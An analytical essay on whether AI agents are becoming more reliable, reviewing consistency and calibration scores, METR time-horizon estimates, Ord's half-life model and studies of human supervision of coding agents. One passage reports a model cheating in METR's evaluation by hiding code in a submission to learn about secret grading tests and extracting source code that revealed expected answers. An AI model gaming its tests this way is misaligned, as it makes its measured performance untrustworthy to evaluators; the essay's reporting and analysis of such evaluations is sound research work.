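Calibration improved a great deal, but partly because accuracy rose. An agent that always reports complete confidence gets a calibration score equal to its accuracy, so it becomes better calibrated just by failing less. Something similar seems to have happened on the airline test, where the study found every model severely overconfident. If the three models in the table were overconfident at all levels, their scores imply an average stated confidence of about 88 percent for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.2, and about 91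 percent for GPT-5.5. Confidence hardly changed while accuracy almost quadrupled. There are exceptions. Newer Claude models showed a modest improvement on the same test, and on GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 was well calibrated and Opus 4.7 was underconfident.

Discrimination doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on whether successes receive higher confidence than failures. It is also closer to what premise 1 claims about users. On the airline test, discrimination generally improved, but for most models, acting only on the high-confidence answers would have been no better than choosing answers at random. On GAIA, it did not improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models. The second complaint therefore has support too, though the test is limited because the agents rated their confidence only after finishing, and users have other ways to anticipate failure, such as remembering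 which kinds of request went wrong before.

Agents became much better at following rules, but the violations that remained were only slightly less serious. On the airline test, Claude 3 Haiku completed only 36 percent of its tasks without a violation, compared with about 95 percent for the two newer models. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but the averages on the dashboard are above medium. The study gives a violation a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Tasks in which GPT-5.5 broke a rule had an average weight of 0.6, compared with 0.7 for Claude 3 Haiku.

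Most agents seemed to recover almost perfectly from tool faults, with 14 of the 15 scoring 0.95 or more on GAIA. One might expect a system with a goal to persist after an error, but this test of persistence may have been quite easy. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the software that creates a fault then retries the call itself up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 percent chance of success. An agent would see an error only if all three retries failed, which happens on about 2 percent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so most agents would rarely have had anything to recover from. The study describes its faults and format changes as a small part of what agents meet in real use.

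Rewording the request caused more trouble. On GAIA, one agent kept only 66 percent of its original accuracy when the questions were reworded in casual language, while another lost none. Misreading a question may do more harm there than in the airline test, because the agent can spend the rest of the task searching for the wrong thing. The robustness scores divide accuracy under the new conditions by normal accuracy and ignore any improvement. This favors weak agents, because they have little accuracy to lose. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, got a perfect score for rewording on the airline test even though it solved only about a fifth of the tasks.

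The newest models in the results are from May 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 came out too late for the researchers to test, and the study includes none of the leading models released since then.

### Can an accurate agent be unreliable?

Rabanser and colleagues present reliability as independent of capability. They argue that a highly capable agent can be unreliable and that a less capable one can be reliable at the things it does. In their blog post, they say they designed the reliability scores so that better accuracy would not automatically raise them.

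For outcome consistency, this is only partly true. The formula (2*p* − 1)² is convex (its graph is U-shaped), so its average across tasks is at least its value at the average *p*. An agent with average accuracy *A* over all tasks must therefore have an outcome consistency of at least (2*A* − 1)².

At 50 percent accuracy this minimum is 0, and the agent can be anything from as random as a coin toss to perfectly consistent. The minimum rises to 0.36 at 80 percent accuracy, 0.64 at 90 percent, and 0.96 at 99 percent. An agent that fails 1 percent of the time fails too rarely to count as inconsistent by this measure, even if its failures are entirely random. An agent that nearly always fails must also count as consistent.

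Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 are equally far from 50 percent accuracy, so both have a minimum score of about 0.35. GPT-5.2, at 60.3 percent, has a minimum of only 0.04. Measuring how far each model got from its own minimum toward a perfect score removes this effect. Claude 3 Haiku covered 63 percent of that distance, GPT-5.2 79 percent and GPT-5.5 74 percent. GPT-5.5's higher raw score in the table therefore doesn't show that it was steadier than GPT-5.2. With only 26 tasks, differences of this size may also be due to chance.

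Rabanser and colleagues answer a similar objection in an appendix to the study, that there is no reason to measure reliability separately because a good enough model will be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent with 100 percent accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but they call the point "practically vacuous" because current models are far from that level on realistic tests and researchers keep writing harder ones. They argue that agents with equal accuracy below 100 percent can still differ in how predictably they fail.

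This reply works well for most of the agents in the study. Few of them exceed 80 percent accuracy on either test, and at that level consistency can still vary over most of its range. The reply works less well as accuracy rises, because the lowest possible consistency rises too, and this limit matters well before accuracy reaches 100 percent. For an agent with 95 percent accuracy, outcome consistency can only vary between 0.81 and 1.

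An agent with a high consistency score may still fail too often for the customer. If an airline's agent handles a million refunds with 99 percent accuracy, it gets 10,000 wrong, but its consistency score will be at least 0.96 even if nobody can predict which refunds it will get wrong. In the blog post, Rabanser and colleagues estimated that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need between 99.9 and 99.999 percent accuracy before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. They did not think agents built on language models were on track to reach this. They conceded that a straight line through their February results would bring agents to perfect reliability in three years, but they doubted this projection because they expected the step from 90 to 99 percent to be about as hard as the step from 99 to 99.9.

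The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues list. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and few of the tasks resemble the long projects that researchers use to measure time horizons. The researchers ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, and another could have produced a different pattern of failures. The safety results depend on GPT-4o's judgment, which may be unreliable. The models ran at zero temperature, which may make them look more consistent than they would be in a product that uses a higher temperature to get better answers. The choice of twelve scores is partly subjective, although the researchers fixed the list before they ran the experiments.

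### Reliability when agents almost always succeed

On some benchmarks, agents are already so accurate that there is little room for inconsistency. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, studied one of these, CORE-Bench, in which an agent receives the code and data behind a published scientific paper and must run the analysis and report a particular result. They checked records of the agents' work and found tasks with wrong answer keys and tasks with shortcuts, such as a result already saved in a file. They made a corrected version with 39 tasks.

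The best agents still came close to a perfect score. In OpenAI's Codex scaffold, GPT-5 completed 84.6 percent of the tasks, GPT-5.1 87.2 percent, GPT-5.2 94.9 percent, GPT-5.3-Codex 97.4 percent and GPT-5.4 94.9 percent. The last two scores differ by one task.

Nadgir and colleagues ran each of these five agents another five times and applied some of the Princeton scores. The more accurate agents were also more consistent, which looks like evidence that reliability does not lag behind capability, though the pattern is partly arithmetic. The agents passed 93 percent of the time on average, and at that accuracy outcome consistency cannot be lower than 0.74. The most accurate agent also varied least in how much text it used from run to run, which is better evidence because high accuracy doesn't force it. These models may therefore really have become steadier at this kind of work, but Nadgir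 and colleagues note that five related models on 39 tasks are a small sample.

The agents' confidence reports were very poor. They passed 93 percent of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32.1 percent, the opposite of the overconfidence in the airline test. They reported lower confidence when more of their commands had failed, but failed commands had no relation to whether the final answer was right. None of the five agents clearly beat random guessing at telling its successes from its failures. A company that had a person check every answer with less than 50 percent confidence would have paid for many checks of correct work.

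Nadgir and colleagues also found that reliability depends heavily on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 completed 94.9 percent of the tasks in Codex but 51.3 percent in CORE-Agent, a scaffold built for the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 had the same accuracy, 82.1 percent, in CORE-Agent and another scaffold, OpenCode, but its results differed between the two on 12 of the 39 tasks, almost a third.

The scaffold also affected how agents failed. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures by the three models they tried in several scaffolds. In 18, the agent calculated or reported the wrong quantity, in 14 it ran out of time while trying one repair after another, and in seven it gave up without an answer. All seven of those cases happened in OpenCode or CORE-Agent, and none in OpenAI's or Anthropic's own scaffold, so giving up may partly reflect the scaffold, even though it may look like the clearest sign of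 a weakly held goal.

In a separate experiment, five of the researchers reproduced results from 20 papers, sometimes alone and sometimes with Codex running GPT-5.4. Working alone took them about 2.1 times as long. Codex completed the reproduction without help in 19 of its 25 sessions, after a person had set it up and started it. In one of the other six, it made major errors and a person had to redirect it.

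## Longer tasks and the claim that reliability is improving quickly

Rabanser and colleagues gave every model the same fairly short tasks. People who think premise 1 will soon be out of date usually point instead to evidence that agents can now complete much longer tasks. In early 2025, the best agents had an even chance of finishing a software job that took a skilled person about an hour. By November 2026, they could finish jobs that take about a work week. There are many chances to go wrong in a long job, so an agent that completes one must be making fewer mistakes per hour of work or fixing more of them.

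Most of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. If they are right, agents have been getting more reliable all along, and a fixed set of short tasks is a poor way to measure that improvement.

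### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, to do the task as fast as they can with the same instructions as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow attempt raises less than it would raise an ordinary average. When METR has no reliable time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate. The version of the test introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, from one-second questions to projects of more than 20 hours.

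The agent then attempts each task about six times, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that starts near 100 percent for very short tasks and falls toward zero for very long ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the equation, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

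where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is *h*. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80 percent, or *h* divided by 4^(1/β). With *h* at 10 hours and β at 1, for example, the 80 percent horizon is 2.5 hours. If β is 0.6, it is only about one hour.

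METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a person. A ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for ten hours, though people often read it that way. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are also new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

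### From minutes to a work week

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When the paper was first published, the leading model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon grew faster over the next year. The table shows estimates from METR and, for Claude Opus 4.5, from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR.

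| Model | METR added its estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March she thought this was much too low, and guessed that it would exceed 100 hours if anyone could still measure it. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons had recently been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, when AI companies would no longer be able to increase spending on reinforcement learning (training by reward) so quickly.

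The slowdown had not arrived by November, when METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year. A 40-hour week is well short of Cotra's 100 hours, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since GPT-6 Astra.

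### How far to trust the figures

The horizon of any one model is very uncertain. For Opus 4.6, METR's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved so many of the tasks that few were left to show where its limit was. The lengths of the long tasks are also the least well measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions. The other lengths are estimates, as are most of the human times in the November update. In May, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

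A few tasks can substantially change a model's measured horizon. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems on which the model did unusually well, and Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them. METR also thinks its longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. Its estimates of task length are often wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction, so the longest estimates tend to be too high. Correcting for this might lower the leading horizons by about 30 percent, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60 percent.

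Cheating has also made time horizons harder to measure. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, it hid code in a trial submission to learn about the secret tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code that explained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts, so a single figure would have meant little.

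The estimated growth rate is much more certain than any individual horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous forum author, allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent. This makes sense, because if every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon halves and the time between doublings stays the same. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which the author did not have the data to check.

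Using results for 26 models, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. Leading models passed through the easy range shortly before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the acceleration researchers noticed in 2024 may come from the tasks. This effect cannot explain the growth since then, which has all been above 30 minutes.

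### Why small errors matter in long tasks

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the task. If mistakes are independent, the agent's chance of success is *p*ⁿ. An agent that is right 99 percent of the time at each step will finish a 10-step task about 90 percent of the time and a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time.

By the same arithmetic, small improvements in accuracy are valuable. An agent that is 99 percent accurate per step has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. An agent that is 99.9 percent accurate has an even chance of finishing one of 693 steps. On a test of single steps, the second agent would score only 0.9 percentage points higher, though it can do tasks ten times as long.

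Few real tasks are ruined by a single mistake. A coding agent that writes a faulty line can run the program, read the error message and fix the line. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes does as well as one that gets 99.9 percent right and fixes none. An agent's time horizon can therefore grow because it makes fewer mistakes or because it corrects more of them. Correcting mistakes is closer to what people mean by pursuing a goal, because the agent has to notice that it is off course and return.

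### A half-life for AI agents

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Success then falls in the way that a radioactive substance decays. If *h* is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

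P(success) = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

An agent with a 10-hour horizon completes half of the 10-hour tasks, a quarter of the 20-hour tasks and an eighth of the 30-hour tasks. Ord found that this model fitted the results of Kwa and colleagues well. He took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many smaller ones, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. He left open whether the model holds for other kinds of task.

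Under the model, an agent can be trusted only with tasks much shorter than its horizon. The table gives these task lengths for a horizon of 10 hours. The last three columns show how long the agent would take to reach each level of reliability on 10-hour tasks, first in doublings of the horizon and then in months at the two most often quoted doubling rates.

| Success rate | Longest task | Doublings needed | Months, if doubling takes 7 | Months, if doubling takes 4 |
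|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.6 | 11 | 7 |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 2.7 | 19 | 11 |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 6.1 | 43 | 24 |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 9.4 | 66 | 38 |

At the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports, the wait for 99 percent reliability is 22 months. The same agent can complete ten-hour tasks and still be too unreliable to trust with a ten-minute task, so its failures on short tasks do not necessarily mean that claims about the longer ones were exaggerated.

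Measured 80 percent horizons are shorter than Ord's model predicts. Kwa and colleagues found them to be about a fifth as long as the 50 percent horizons, while the model's constant failure rate would make them about a third as long. The gap was wider for Opus 4.6. It had a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, so the model predicts an 80 percent horizon of almost four hours, but the measured one was only a little over an hour.

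Some of that gap comes from METR's method. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, and a logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming flatter. METR tried changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve the model's record. The new figures are much closer to Ord's prediction.

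Occasional failures on easy tasks matter more at higher standards of reliability. Extending METR's original curve for Opus 4.6 to 99 percent success gives a horizon of well under a minute, while the modified data give roughly five minutes and Ord's formula gives ten. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and the result would depend heavily on the method and on any faulty tasks. It expects them to grow about as fast as the 50 and 80 percent horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates. That is reasonable if failures on easy tasks become rarer as models improve, but if some persist, the 50 percent horizon could keep doubling while the 99 percent horizon stays the same.

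The second departure is in how the failures are distributed. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt carried an independent risk that depended only on the task's length, all six attempts would have the same result on only about 5 percent of these tasks, but they did on about two thirds. The smooth decline in success therefore comes largely from mixing tasks that GPT-5 could do with tasks it couldn't. A model that fails the same task every time probably lacks something the task needs, such as a skill or a piece of knowledge. Losing sight of the goal would more likely produce mixed results.

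Mixed results were more common on the longest tasks. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and another ten only some of the time. Premise 1 describes this behavior, which appeared in the model with the longest horizon at the time.

Ord also noticed that as tasks got longer, the success rate of people in METR's data fell more slowly than his curve. He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

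### When one mistake leads to another

The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that an agent is as accurate at step 500 as at step 1. Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). To measure how well a model carries out a plan, separately from whether it can make one, they gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At every turn, they gave the model one or more of the words, and it had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or decisions.

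Small models did the first step almost perfectly, but larger models stayed accurate for many more turns. A test of the first step alone would have shown almost no difference between them. The illusion in the paper's title is that progress looks slow on short tasks even when the length of task a model can complete is growing fast.

Accuracy also fell as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers gave the models made-up histories in which a chosen share of the earlier totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at a later turn. The models made more new errors when the history contained more errors. Accuracy fell somewhat with longer histories even when all the earlier answers were correct, but past errors made the decline worse, and using a larger model did not solve the problem.

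This result is some of the better evidence for weak agency. A bookkeeper who finds a wrong total in the ledger has a reason to be more careful. But these models had learned from human text to continue a document in the way it began, and a document that begins with mistakes usually goes on to contain more. Their earlier output influenced what they did next more than it should have if they were firmly following the instruction.

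By contrast, Sinha and colleagues found that the accuracy of models that reason before they answer did not depend on how many errors the history contained. These models could also carry out much longer runs in a single turn. Claude 4 Sonnet managed about 430 steps and GPT-5 more than 1,000. Companies now train nearly all their leading agents to reason in this way, so the effect of earlier errors may apply more to the models of 2024 than to current products. Adding up numbers is also an unusually simple task, with nothing to distract a model.

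Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found similar problems. In one study, web-browsing agents that succeeded on 40 to 50 percent of short tasks fell below 10 percent when the same task came in the middle of a long history, mostly because they lost track of the original objective or kept repeating useless actions. In another, coding agents in long conversations kept reopening files they had already read and retrying commands that had already failed. Albayaydh and colleagues conclude that failures grow faster than task length. Much of their evidence comes from models that are one or two years old, and the growth of time horizons since then suggests that newer agents have these problems less often, at least when they write code.

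### How both trends can be true

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved only a little, while METR's results suggest that it is improving very quickly. Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistently an agent behaves on a fixed set of tasks, whereas METR measures how long a task can be before the agent's success rate falls below a fixed level.

A small example shows how the two can diverge. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, which would take a person 1, 10 and 40 hours. Suppose also that an agent follows Ord's formula, and that a newer model raises its 50 percent horizon from 10 hours to 40. The table gives its chance of success on each task and its outcome consistency, (2*p* − 1)².

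| Task | Success, 10-hour horizon | Consistency | Success, 40-hour horizon | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 0.75 | 98% | 0.93 |
| 10 hours | 50% | 0.00 | 84% | 0.46 |
| 40 hours | 6% | 0.77 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Average | 50% | 0.51 | 77% | 0.47 |

The horizon has quadrupled and accuracy has risen from 50 to 77 percent, but average consistency has fallen slightly. The agent became more consistent on the two shorter tasks. On the longest, it went from failing almost every time to succeeding half the time, which lowers its consistency score. A benchmark with tasks of many lengths will have some near the agent's current limit, and these keep the average down until the agent can reliably complete even the longest tasks. This may partly explain why the most and least accurate agents in the study were equally consistent on GAIA.

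The two groups also disagree less than it seems about how hard high reliability will be to reach. Rabanser and colleagues expected the step from 90 to 99 percent to be about as hard as the step from 99 to 99.9. Ord's model gives the same result, since each step requires the horizon to double a little over three times, which would take about a year at METR's latest rate. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, it should complete about 98 percent of one-hour tasks. Rabanser and colleagues set a range of 99.9 to 99.999 percent for unsupervised high-stakes work. On one-hour tasks, it would take about 15 more months of growth to reach the low end of that range and more than three years to reach the high end.

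These dates come from a formula that is too optimistic about easy tasks, so they are closer to a best case than to a forecast. They do show that if an agent's horizon doubles every few months, a customer who gives it the same one-hour job each month will see its failure rate fall from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100, but will still have to check the work. If the customer gives it longer jobs as it improves, the failure rate may not fall at all.

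### Whether the tasks are too tidy

Critics of METR's time horizon most often object that its tasks are unlike real work. Each task is self-contained, has clear instructions and ends in a result that a program can check. Reinforcement learning works best on this kind of task, so agents might be improving quickly on these tasks and slowly on other work. METR largely accepts this description of its tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged all of their work than when automatic tests did.

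Lower performance on messy work would not by itself undermine the trend. If messiness divided every horizon by ten, agents would reach each task length later but improve at the same rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other activities, including driving and operating a computer through its screen, and found similar exponential growth in most of them, though the horizons were very different. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

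The harder challenge is that the gap between METR's trend and performance on real work may be growing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Ramez Naam (2026) compares the trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own employees' use of AI. He reports that the real research tasks models complete 80 percent of the time are far shorter than the trend implies. Faisal gives Naam's figures as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart for the same models gives roughly six and nine hours, which is 41 and 33 times longer. Naam also reports that the task length measured at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated length, so the gap about tripled.

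The comparison has weaknesses. Naam did not have METR measurements for these models, so he estimated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Employees know their own code, so they would finish a job faster than the newcomers METR times, and the same job would count as shorter. Some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Employees also tend to give a better model harder work, which would hide some of its improvement. But it would take several such distortions at once to produce a 33-fold difference, and OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on those in METR's original test.

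Other evidence from the same month supports this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models were tested on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. METR's update included a few tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse than people on them, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the result did not surprise him.

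So the reply to premise 1 succeeds for well-specified work with a checkable result, especially in software. Agents are quickly becoming more reliable at such work for any given length of task. They are also improving at the other work companies buy them to do, but how quickly is much less certain, and premise 1 still describes the products fairly for that work.

### What longer tasks reveal about agency

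The growth in task length bears more directly on agency than the trend in reliability does. Having a goal partly means keeping to it through many steps and setbacks. An agent that easily lost its goal could hardly debug a complicated system for the equivalent of several days, when each repair reveals a new problem. Uneven results on repeated short tasks are weaker evidence about agency, since a determined worker can be inconsistent too.

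Yet a long horizon does not measure persistence. The agent may finish in a fraction of the time a human would need, and the scaffold repeats the task at every step. Its horizon would also grow if it became more accurate at each step without holding the goal any more firmly. METR also supplies the full goal and a definition of success, so the agent never has to decide whether a goal is worth keeping.

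Cotra's account of very long projects gives another reason for caution. She points out that several people could not usefully share a one-hour debugging job, because each action depends on everything before it. But a month-long project divides into parts, such as a checkout page and an inventory panel, and a team will often finish it faster than one person. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that could dependably do 80 hours of work might manage projects of almost any size, with some agents assigning the parts, others doing them, and all keeping written records. Cotra doubts this would work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it in ways that records do not capture.

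If it did work, a group of agents could pursue an aim for a year even if no single run lasted more than a few hours. The aim would persist in the plans, task lists and instructions that the agents pass to one another. The system could then have more than weak agency even if each agent in it had only weak agency.

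## What human supervision of agents shows

In METR's tests, an agent works alone until it finishes or fails. In a business, somebody usually reads the agent's plan, approves its commands or corrects what it produces. According to premise 2, agents do useful work only under such heavy supervision, and premise 3 attributes the supervision to weak agency. This explanation makes sense if people supervise agents because the agents would otherwise stop pursuing the task, but people also supervise them for other reasons.

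### Four reasons to supervise a coding agent

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to let customers pay with gift cards, and an engineer supervises the work. She might have to step in for any of these reasons:

1. The agent loses the goal. It notices a failing test in the shipping code, starts rewriting that code and never returns to the gift cards, so she has to send it back.
2. The agent keeps the goal but makes a mistake. It deducts the gift card before it calculates sales tax, when the tax should come first.
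3. A mistake would be too costly. The code is correct, but the shop requires a second person to approve any change to its payment system, because one error could overcharge thousands of customers.
4. The shop hasn't said what it wants. The agent allows one gift card per order, and the manager realizes when she sees the page that customers should be able to combine several.

Only the shipping detour is direct evidence of weak agency, because there the engineer provides the persistence that the agent lacks. In the other cases, the agent needs a fact about tax, a permission, or a decision, and it would need these no matter how firmly it held its goal.

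A manager counting the engineer's interventions would count one in each case. Even the detour might be reasonable, since the shop may be unable to release anything until the shipping test passes. To find out, the engineer would have to leave the agent alone and see whether it went back to the gift cards, but a business with a deadline has little reason to wait.

### Why companies build simple agents

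In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people who build agents how they design and check them. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and ran an online survey. Of the 306 valid responses, 86 described a system in use or in a pilot.

In 68 percent of these systems, the agent took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and in 47 percent it took fewer than five, based on 60 responses. The paper's other headline figure, that 74 percent "depend primarily on human evaluation", is less reliable. It comes from only 31 responses, so its margin of error is about 15 percentage points. Respondents could also choose several methods, and 52 percent used a language model as a judge, usually along with human checks. The 74 percent figure combines checks during development with checks on agents in use.

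Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, one agent that handles insurance approvals always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Teams limited the number of steps because the problems were complex, the agent's planning varied from run to run, and long runs took too much time. Six teams let their agents read data but not change anything. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with strict automated tests.

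Most of these reasons concern mistakes and their consequences. Few of the tasks could be checked quickly and automatically, and the insurance team could learn of an error only later, through a financial loss or a delay for a patient. The teams came closest to describing a lost goal when they cited unpredictable planning, but an agent's plans can vary while its goal stays the same.

The step limits are poor evidence about agency because the builders imposed them. Many of these systems are closer to workflows than to agents, as Anthropic's guide for developers defines those terms. The teams also used 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as lasting estimates.

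### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It measures the length of a turn, which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, though that length then fell somewhat as many new users joined.

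Turns lengthened gradually. Better models alone should have lengthened them suddenly with each release, so Anthropic thinks users were also learning to trust the agent with more. It concludes there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic suggests that they had stopped approving every step and were watching for trouble instead. They may also have attempted harder tasks, and people who distrusted the agent may have quit before their 750th session. Some of the beginners' supervision was the product's default, since it asked for approval before each action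 unless the user changed a setting.

Anthropic also had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. The table lists the common causes and the reasons for supervision that each might reflect.

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Possible reason for supervision |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | A mistake, an unstated wish or a lost goal |
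| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | A mistake or a lost goal |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | None of the four |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing | 7% | Costly mistakes, or none of the four |
| They changed the requirements | 5% | An unstated wish |

None of these categories is specific to agents that lost track of their goal. Either of the first two rows could include an agent that had strayed from its task, but also one that had misread a file or was waiting for a slow program.

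These figures come from a company that sells the agent and benefits if customers think it needs little supervision. An independent study, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3 percent of turns, and users interrupted it or objected to its work in about half. Anthropic had reported that Claude asked questions more often than users interrupted it, but the opposite was true in these sessions.

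Many of the objections were probably about details. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who kept to one aim and meticulously corrected the agent's work. The 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings gave clearer evidence of lost goals. Baumann and colleagues read these and found that users had often ended the session before the agent could deliver anything, or that the agent had produced work entirely unrelated to the request. An agent might do unrelated work because it lost the goal or because it never understood the request. But these were the worst 50 of almost 18,000 sessions, and a language model rated 87.5 percent of all sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success.

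### Supervising the plan or the steps

More recent figures suggest that users supervise an agent's plans much more closely than its individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission to act, but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. A quarter of sessions start with the permission requests switched off. In August, Anthropic began handing these approvals to an automated check by default. Users may have approved so many requests because nearly all were safe, or because they had stopped reading them. Either way, the requests did little to keep the agent on its task.

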